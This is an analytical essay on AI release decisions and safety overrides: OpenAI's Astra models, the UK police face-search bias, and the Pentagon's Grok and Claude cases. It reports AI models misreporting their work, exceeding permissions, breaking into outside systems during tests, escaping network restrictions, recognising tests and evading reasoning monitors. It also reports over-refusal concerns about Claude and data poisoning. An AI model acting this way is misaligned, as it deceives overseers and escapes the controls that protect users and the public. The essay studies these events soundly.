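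When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI never said that it might abandon the model. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, and suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

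In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. The two-week training pause after the break-in covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

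By 1 September the evidence of danger was stronger. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

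Even so, OpenAI decided it could release the model because it judged that the safeguards had also improved. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it into complying, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

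The first customers got access on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that these were a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. The time from the first warning to the release was 27 days.

OpenAI delayed the release and then approved it with conditions. No one overrode a refusal, because the framework permits the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. That requirement appears to have had some force, since OpenAI accepted both the delay and limits that made the product worse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. But OpenAI itself decided both that Astra was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards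 and that the new safeguards were strong enough.

Outside evidence on Astra's behaviour is less favourable. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. OpenAI had found that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Both results can be true if Astra behaves well in the situations OpenAI built and worse in others. OpenAI's claim about Astra's restraint, which was part of its case for release, is therefore less general than it sounds.

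### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after the first customers received GPT-6 Astra. The company confirmed the decision on the day the Wall Street Journal reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Journal's report included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI had planned to release the model within days or weeks, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's detailed Greek summary of the Journal's report.

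GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how far a model does what people want. It misreported its actions, exceeded its permissions, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. In the long-horizon model, too, the persistence that made it useful led it past its restrictions. A model with this kind of fault is hard to hold back because the fault comes with an improvement that customers want.

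Jain is a named official speaking on the record, so the decision and the general reasons for it are well supported. It is less clear how far the model fell short. Rai quotes Jain as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow miss, but press accounts include no test scores. They also do not report who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for release.

### Was the refusal cheap?

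OpenAI may have refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because it could do without the model. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had introduced two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and that a spokesperson promised more soon. GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model from the same generation as the cancelled one, also went on sale that autumn.

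OpenAI did not have to throw away much of its work either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults and train for the correct behaviour. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version of Astra than they would have if the planned October launch had gone ahead.

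A release could also have hurt OpenAI. In the preceding weeks the company had disclosed several incidents in which its agents had broken into outside systems or targeted government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed a call to slow AI development. Releasing a model that was worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions would have given the company's critics a strong argument.

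OpenAI did make some sacrifices. It cancelled the launch of a more capable model one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products and where it competes with Anthropic for software developers. It also had to say publicly that its newest model was more deceptive than the one it was selling. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described a "heated battle" between the two companies for business customers. By November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, though Bloomberg does not link the postponement to the cancelled release. These sacrifices make it unlikely that the refusal was only a gesture, but they are small compared with having no flagship model to sell.

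The case therefore doesn't show whether the developer would refuse any model that falls below its standard, whatever the consequences, or would weigh each case, like the case-by-case reviewer in the ambulance example, and refuse only when delay would do little harm. Either kind of developer would have refused a model that narrowly failed while a good predecessor was on sale. They would act differently if a model fell just as far short and the developer had no other competitive product. No public case of that kind has occurred at OpenAI.

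The August decision on GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether the cost of delay determines if a safety refusal holds. GPT-6 Astra was a larger advance than an ordinary update, so a long delay would probably have cost more, and OpenAI released it within four weeks. That is consistent with cost being the deciding factor, but the two models also had different problems. A developer can reduce the danger of misuse by blocking certain requests and limiting who may use certain functions. These measures don't easily work for a model that misreports its own work, because the fault can appear in any task for any user, and correcting it may require more training. OpenAI may have released one model and cancelled the other simply because it could restrict the first model's dangerous functions in time.

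### A higher bar for the public

Jain said that OpenAI also wants its models to be safe inside the company, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. A model can therefore fail the standard for public release and still be acceptable for internal use. The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra covered public release, and Jain's statement does not rule out that employees kept using the model.

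A higher standard for public release is reasonable because a public model has far more users, some of them malicious, and the developer can't supervise them as closely as its own staff. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer had access to the agents involved. Employees may also give an internal model access to research systems that no customer can reach. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI accepts that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as public release.

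OpenAI did accept a major interruption to its internal work in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, testing and the use of tools with its most capable models. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

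The halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through software flaws and configuration errors. The company fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The search for new faults is better evidence of seriousness than the length of the halt. Still, OpenAI's leaders decided when the repairs were good enough, while competitors continued to develop their own models.

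### The model that came next

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a fault similar to one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new Astra and its lighter companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The system card has a section called "Blocker Deception".

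OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not report its actions honestly, and less than two months later the company released a model that had also become worse at reporting its work. The new fault may be milder, and leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than claiming work that was never done, although both can mislead a user about whether a task succeeded. The highlights that thezvi quotes compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show whether OpenAI had fixed most of the problem or had become more tolerant of it. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help show which.

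Commercial pressure remained. Bloomberg noted that the release came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing alone does not prove that competition influenced the safety decision, and OpenAI was strict on some points. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company had tightened its default cyber restrictions, and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI also disclosed the reporting fault and said it was investigating the cause. In April 2025, by contrast, it had released a model without testing for the fault that caused the trouble.

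A more worrying result is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer will see fewer reasons to refuse to release it. Thezvi argues that unchanged alignment scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. This is a commentator's inference, but the concern is sound, because even a developer that never breaks its own refusals will release unsafe models if its tests stop finding their faults.

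### Refusals and overrides that stay unseen

Outsiders learn of only some of the objections a developer's staff raise to a release. A company may drop a model before announcing it, and nobody outside will know there was a refusal. It may also release a model over its testers' objections, and if nothing goes visibly wrong, the objections may never become public.

Each of the OpenAI cases became public for a particular reason. Employees anonymously told a newspaper about the rushed tests of 2024. Several current and former employees had also signed a letter asking AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements, which suggests that others felt unable to speak. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts of April 2025 when it had to explain behaviour that users had noticed in the model. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account of testers'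 doubts concerns the one that failed. OpenAI itself announced most of the 2026 cases, at a time when it wanted to show that it took safety seriously.

These filters make it impossible to calculate how often developers keep to their refusals. Suppose a company faces 20 serious internal objections, upholds ten and overrides ten, so it keeps to its refusals 50% of the time. If half of the upheld refusals become public but only one in ten of the overrides, outsiders see five refusals and one override, and conclude that the rate is 83%. If those disclosure rates are reversed, outsiders see one refusal and five overrides, and the apparent rate falls to 17%.

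The publicly known cases could be biased in either direction. Companies have a reason to publicise restraint and hide overrides, but overrides that cause public harm lead to news coverage and lawsuits, while a sensible decision to drop a bad version gets no attention. Unpublicised refusals may even be the most common type, since developers routinely test several versions of a model and release only some of them. Other developers may have hidden cases of both kinds.

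Even when a company announces that it has lifted a restriction, it may do so too late for outsiders to question the evidence beforehand. OpenAI described its pause on the long-horizon model several weeks after it had begun to restore access, and it announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October.

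## What happened when police and military users needed a system that officials had rejected?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could keep using an earlier model. Police forces and military officials have claimed a greater need for AI systems, saying that losing one, or part of its output, would damage investigations or put troops at risk.

Three public cases test this claim. British police chiefs restricted a biased face search in 2024 and lifted the restriction the following month. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) allowed the AI model Grok onto its classified systems in 2026 despite security warnings. That year it also set out to remove another model, Claude, which took more than seven months. Officials rejected Claude only in a loose sense, because they objected to its developer's terms rather than to a technical fault.

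### A restriction on police face searches

British police can search for a face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, and an algorithm made by the company Cognitec looks for similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The *Summary* describes tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute.

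The algorithm scores each stored photograph on its similarity to the submitted picture and returns only those that score above a set level, the match threshold. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people. A higher threshold removes more lookalikes from the results, but it also removes some genuine matches, such as those where the submitted picture is blurred. A lower threshold returns more genuine matches along with more lookalikes.

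In a database this large, small differences in accuracy matter a great deal. Suppose the wanted person has never been in custody, and each of 19 million independent comparisons has a one in 100 million chance of producing a false match (an invented figure). The search then has about a 17% chance of returning at least one innocent person. If the chance per comparison is one in 10 million, that rises to about 85%. A single threshold can produce both results if the algorithm is worse at telling apart faces in one group than in another.

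Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the NPL had found the facial recognition algorithm more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned one fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

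The higher threshold was a restriction because forces kept the system, and its reversal was an override. The case is well documented, since the Home Office has acknowledged the bias and the figures come from the council's documents.

### What the police lost

With 25,000 monthly searches, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean 10,500 fewer searches a month with a result. Some of those results would have pointed only to the wrong people, so losing them would have done no harm, but the two percentages do not show how many.

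In the NPL tests, the algorithm at the setting police use returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. This helps a little in estimating how many genuine matches the higher threshold would have lost, but the loss also depends on how often the right person was in the database. If that was so in half of all searches, the lower threshold would have found the right person in about 49.5% of searches and the higher one in at most 14%, so police would have lost more than 70% of their genuine matches. If it was so in only 15% of searches, the lower threshold would have returned only wrong people in about 41% of all searches, out of the 56% that returned anyone, and the higher threshold could have kept almost all the genuine matches.

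Both possibilities fit the published figures. The calculation assumes that the 56% came from the setting the NPL tested and that real searches work as well as the tests did. The council could have settled the matter by sampling searches that produced a result only at the lower threshold and counting how many identified the right person. Wilding and Boffey report no such count, only the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The figures therefore show that the forces got fewer results, but not whether they lost useful leads, as they claim.

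The harm from false matches is also hard to estimate. Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings the algorithm produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. This ratio is alarming, but the number of people affected depends on the underlying rates. If the rate for white women were 0.001%, nearly one search in 1,000 for a Black woman would return a false match. If it were 0.1%, nearly one in ten would.

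The Home Office's summary gives a 99% success rate for finding the right person but no figure for bias, stating only that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". The success rate doesn't show how often the algorithm returns the wrong people, because a system that returned every photograph in the database would also find the right person every time. The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold forces now use, so outsiders cannot tell how close the worst measured setting is to the one police ordinarily use.

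The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence before acting. This should prevent many errors from harming anyone, and as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But the algorithm picks faces that look similar, so some false matches are difficult for an operator to spot. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

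### Who could undo the restriction

The police forces that wanted more results belonged to the council that had imposed the restriction. Neither the people most exposed to false matches nor the data protection regulator had a part in the decision to reverse it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, more than a year after the reversal, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

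The police were also less dependent on the lower threshold than the quick reversal suggests. They could fall back on the same software at a stricter setting, and until 2013 they had investigated crimes without any national face search. But they had no algorithm that could return as many leads with less bias.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement for the biased algorithm. It said in December 2025 that independent tests had found settings at which the new algorithm showed no significant variation between groups, and that police would test it early in 2026. Wilding and Boffey reported that it should become operational that year. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the existing system. It remains unconfirmed whether forces have started using the new algorithm or stopped using the biased one.

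### Grok and the warnings about its security

The Pentagon approved Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for use despite warnings. In February 2026, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that xAI had signed an agreement for Grok's use on the networks that carry the military's most sensitive work. A defence official confirmed the deal. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available on those networks.

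Four days after that report, the Wall Street Journal described concerns about Grok inside the government. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted the newspaper's findings in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to these accounts, a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA) had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the civilian government, had also raised concerns.

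One reported problem was data poisoning, in which someone feeds a system manipulated information to corrupt its output. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said it was more susceptible to this than other models. For an intelligence analyst, this weakness could be worse than an ordinary error, because an enemy could choose which false conclusion the analyst reaches.

The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had reportedly circulated memos about Grok's safety and then stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Warren also cited the record of Grok's public version, including an estimate that it had produced more than 23,000 sexual images of children. That record gives reason to doubt xAI's safeguards in general, but it is weak evidence about how Grok handles secret documents.

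Hegseth's department could lawfully go ahead with the agreement after hearing the objections from the NSA, the GSA and the responsible-AI chief. In her letter, Warren does not describe any of them as having the power to block it.

The agreement is well established, but the evidence for the warnings is weaker. Most of the people who described them are unnamed, the NSA review is secret, and Warren relied on the newspaper rather than on the review. Her letter also doesn't say whether the NSA finished the review before or after the Pentagon signed. Even so, the Pentagon knew of the reported concerns before much of the later deployment. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and technology, spoke in September of military users working with Grok.

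xAI did not respond when Axios asked about the deal. On the Pentagon's side, Michael said in March that he wanted every leading model on the same terms because he needed redundancy, and in September that users had found Grok "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT. Redundancy is a reason to want another model, and speed is a reason to like this one, but neither answers a concern about data poisoning.

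Warren asked what tests the Pentagon had run on Grok and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA and the GSA had identified. The answers would show whether officials solved the problems, knowingly accepted the risk, or went ahead without doing either.

### Did the Pentagon need Grok?

The timing suggests that dependence was one reason the Pentagon accepted Grok. The Pentagon was threatening to cut off Anthropic, whose model was the only one on its classified networks. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating over classified use, while xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose. Refusing Grok would have left the Pentagon more dependent on a supplier it was preparing to drop.

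But the Pentagon had wanted to work with xAI before this crisis. It awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, when Anthropic still had good relations with the military. Officials may have approved Grok because they wanted many suppliers, because they thought the warnings were exaggerated, or because Musk's company accepted their terms. Nobody has published a record showing how much these reasons mattered compared with the need to replace Claude.

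### Claude and the fear of having no alternative

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, much of it through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the company Palantir that organises intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not fire a weapon. It could still influence attacks, since the military used Claude and other models to help identify potential targets, according to BBC sources cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

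Anthropic's terms had always prohibited two military uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the reasons Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for keeping them. The company believed that Claude could not conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended if used for surveillance.

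The only safety refusal in this case therefore came from the developer, Anthropic, which refused two uses of its model but was otherwise willing to supply it. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, and that he began to worry the software might refuse a request during a future operation. He took the problem to Hegseth. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael said the Pentagon's leaders then realised that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

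Michael's admission is good evidence of alarm, since he was there and the weakness was in his own department. What triggered the alarm is disputed. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson denying that the company had discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters.

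Officials described their dependence on Claude differently to different audiences. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders at a meeting on 24 February that he had many other vendors. At the same meeting, he threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a risk to national security or to obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply essential goods. An unnamed official had already conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Such statements are poor evidence of how dependent officials were, because people in a negotiation have reasons to exaggerate or hide their dependence.

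### An exclusion that was not a safety finding

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military continued to use Claude in the war.

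The Pentagon said the dispute was about the military being able to use technology for all lawful purposes, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect.

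The Pentagon raised one concern about the model's behavior, which was that Claude might refuse to help during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal of some requests in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. But the Pentagon feared losing the system's help, whereas a safety reviewer usually worries about what the system will do when it works.

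The Pentagon's leaders seem to have thought Claude worked well, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to exclude it. The Pentagon's wartime use of Claude is therefore not an example of a military using a model it had found unsafe, but it is evidence of how long a large organisation takes to remove an AI system that its leaders want gone.

### How long did replacement take?

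Several people estimated how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The slow part was undoing each connection to other software, getting the replacement through security reviews, and teaching people to use it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start the transition from the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported the longest estimate, 18 months, which allowed for rebuilding and recertifying systems across the department.

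Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* reports that, according to unnamed insiders, rival models might need months to come close to Claude in warfare. A replacement could therefore take minutes to install and months to approve, and still do the job less well than Claude.

The Pentagon missed the six-month deadline, which fell on 27 August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". If the official is right, removal took 220 days, 39 more than the order allowed but about 40% of the 18 months that some users had feared.

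Accounts of those 220 days conflict. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran. Some parts of the military may have switched much earlier than others. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven. But this cannot fully explain the conflict, because Michael was referring to all Maven work. He had a reason to report progress, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it remains unclear when the department stopped using Claude in Maven.

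### What the switch cost

The Pentagon went from one AI supplier to several in little more than two months. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. An agreement does not, however, mean that a model is ready for every task.

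Less is known about how much performance the military lost. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had an interest in a smooth transition, Michael because he oversaw it and Sankar because his company runs the platform.

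An anonymous official told Vincent that Claude, used at home, could do in 20 minutes what took the official four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's own platform, such as the inability to build AI agents on it, so the gap is not a fair measure of the difference between models. No fair test, in which analysts using Claude and analysts using its replacement do the same intelligence tasks, is public.

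Changing models can also create new dangers. Kahn pointed out that users learn a model's typical mistakes through experience and check for them. After a switch, they may keep looking for Claude's errors and miss its successor's. This risk is greatest in the first months, which in this case fell during a war.

### The position in late 2026

Two courts reached opposite results because the government excluded Anthropic under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the exclusion was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that Anthropic did not meet one law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law, 2–1.

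The appeals court's reasoning matters for any developer that limits the use of its model. The majority accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and held that this was enough to justify the supply chain risk designation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still relied on the company's control over training and possible updates.

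The same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court treated the military's need for AI as a reason to let the Pentagon choose its own supplier, so that need helped the government remove the model it had depended on.

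Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the exclusion remained in force at the start of December.

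It is not entirely clear that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude altogether. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on television on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow. This is narrower than October's statement that all use had stopped. In August the government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities.

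Other parts of the government have moved closer to Anthropic. On 27 October the company announced an agreement with the GSA that offers federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Officials would probably not have promoted Claude this way if they believed the model itself was dangerous.

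### Comparing the three cases

| | Police face search | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Restriction reversed | Deployment despite warnings | Withdrawal slowed by dependence |
| Objection | Bias measured by an independent laboratory | Security concerns reported at two agencies, with the details secret | Dispute over permitted uses, with no finding that the model was unsafe |
| Who could enforce it | A council of the forces using the system | No one outside the Pentagon, as far as is known | The president and the defence secretary |
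| Dependence | Partial, since the stricter setting still worked | Indirect, since the Pentagon was about to drop its only classified model | High at first, lower as other suppliers arrived |
| Outcome | Reversed the following month | In use by September | Use reportedly ended after 220 days |

The strength of the technical objection does not explain these outcomes. The police kept using the system with the best-documented fault, and at its less restrictive setting, while the Pentagon removed a model without claiming that it was technically worse than its rivals.

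Dependence alone doesn't explain these outcomes. The Pentagon was probably more dependent on Claude in February than the police were on the lower threshold, yet it completed the harder change. Its leaders wanted to remove Claude, had the authority to do so, and were willing to pay for substitutes. In the police case, the organisations hampered by the restriction could persuade their own council to lift it. This fits the view that a safety measure is weak when its users control it, but three cases that happened to become public cannot establish a general rule.

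The 220 days are also a warning about withdrawals made for real safety reasons. If the NSA had found a dangerous fault in Claude in February 2026, the Pentagon would still have had to disconnect the model, certify a replacement and retrain its users. Leaders frightened by the fault might have switched Claude off at once and accepted the disruption. Otherwise, the military could have kept using Claude in war for months, knowing it was unsafe.

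## Which rules allow a safety requirement to be set aside?

As far as is publicly known, neither the police chiefs who reversed the restriction on face searches nor the officials who accepted Grok used a formal waiver, though many safety rules provide for one. How much freedom a waiver gives depends on who may grant it, on what grounds and for how long, who must be told, and who can review the decision.

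### Why have exceptions at all?

If a rule cannot be lawfully waived, people may break it secretly. For example, a hospital director who believes that patients will die without an AI system may use it anyway. Nobody then limits the use, watches for the known fault or counts how often this happens, whereas a waiver at least leaves a record under someone's name.

The ambulance example shows roughly how much a lawful exit can help. A service that cannot keep a manual desk loses 60 a year if it obeys a refusal, but bears only 2 of the harm if it secretly uses the unsafe system. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 580 before obeying leaves the service better off.

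Now suppose that the service can apply for a waiver, which carries some burden in fees, restrictions or public embarrassment. This burden has to exceed 11, or services that could keep a desk would close it and apply. It also has to be lower than the expected penalty for secret use, so a penalty just above 110 is enough. Allowing waivers under these conditions cuts the necessary penalty by about four fifths.

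Some harms may be too large to allow any exception. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The prohibition has no exceptions, presumably because no plausible need for speed could outweigh the harm from one mistake.

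### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

The broadest waiver power comes from an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The board may waive any non-statutory requirement, meaning one set by a directive, an instruction or a memo rather than an act of Congress. It can also escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution.

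Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, hiring, authorisations to operate (by which an official accepts the risk of running a system) and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that officials should remove whatever slows down testing, such as a shortage of test sites, or that testing is itself a blocker. The board's power is wide enough for either reading.

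The memo sets no criteria for a waiver beyond the general aim of rapid experimentation and fielding. It contains no time limit, notification requirement or review procedure. Officials are to weigh risk trade-offs as if the country were at war, on the view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The under secretary who sets up the board also receives monthly reports that track AI projects by speed and impact, so the same official controls the waivers and is responsible for how fast the projects move.

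The board cannot waive a statute, such as the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full-rate production. But an AI model that analysts use through a chat window is not a major weapons programme, and many of the checks on it come from the department's own policies.

Hegseth also set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and made meeting it a primary criterion for buying models. If a reviewer needs 60 days to test a model properly, its deployment now misses the target, even though the target is not a waiver.

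Officials can also weaken refusals by making them harder to issue than approvals. Under the January memo, anyone who denies the Pentagon's digital and AI office access to data has seven days to justify the denial to the under secretary. A separate memo on defences against drones takes a similar approach to safety decisions, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Every denial needs a written rationale, which goes to a joint task force. If an official has not decided within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.

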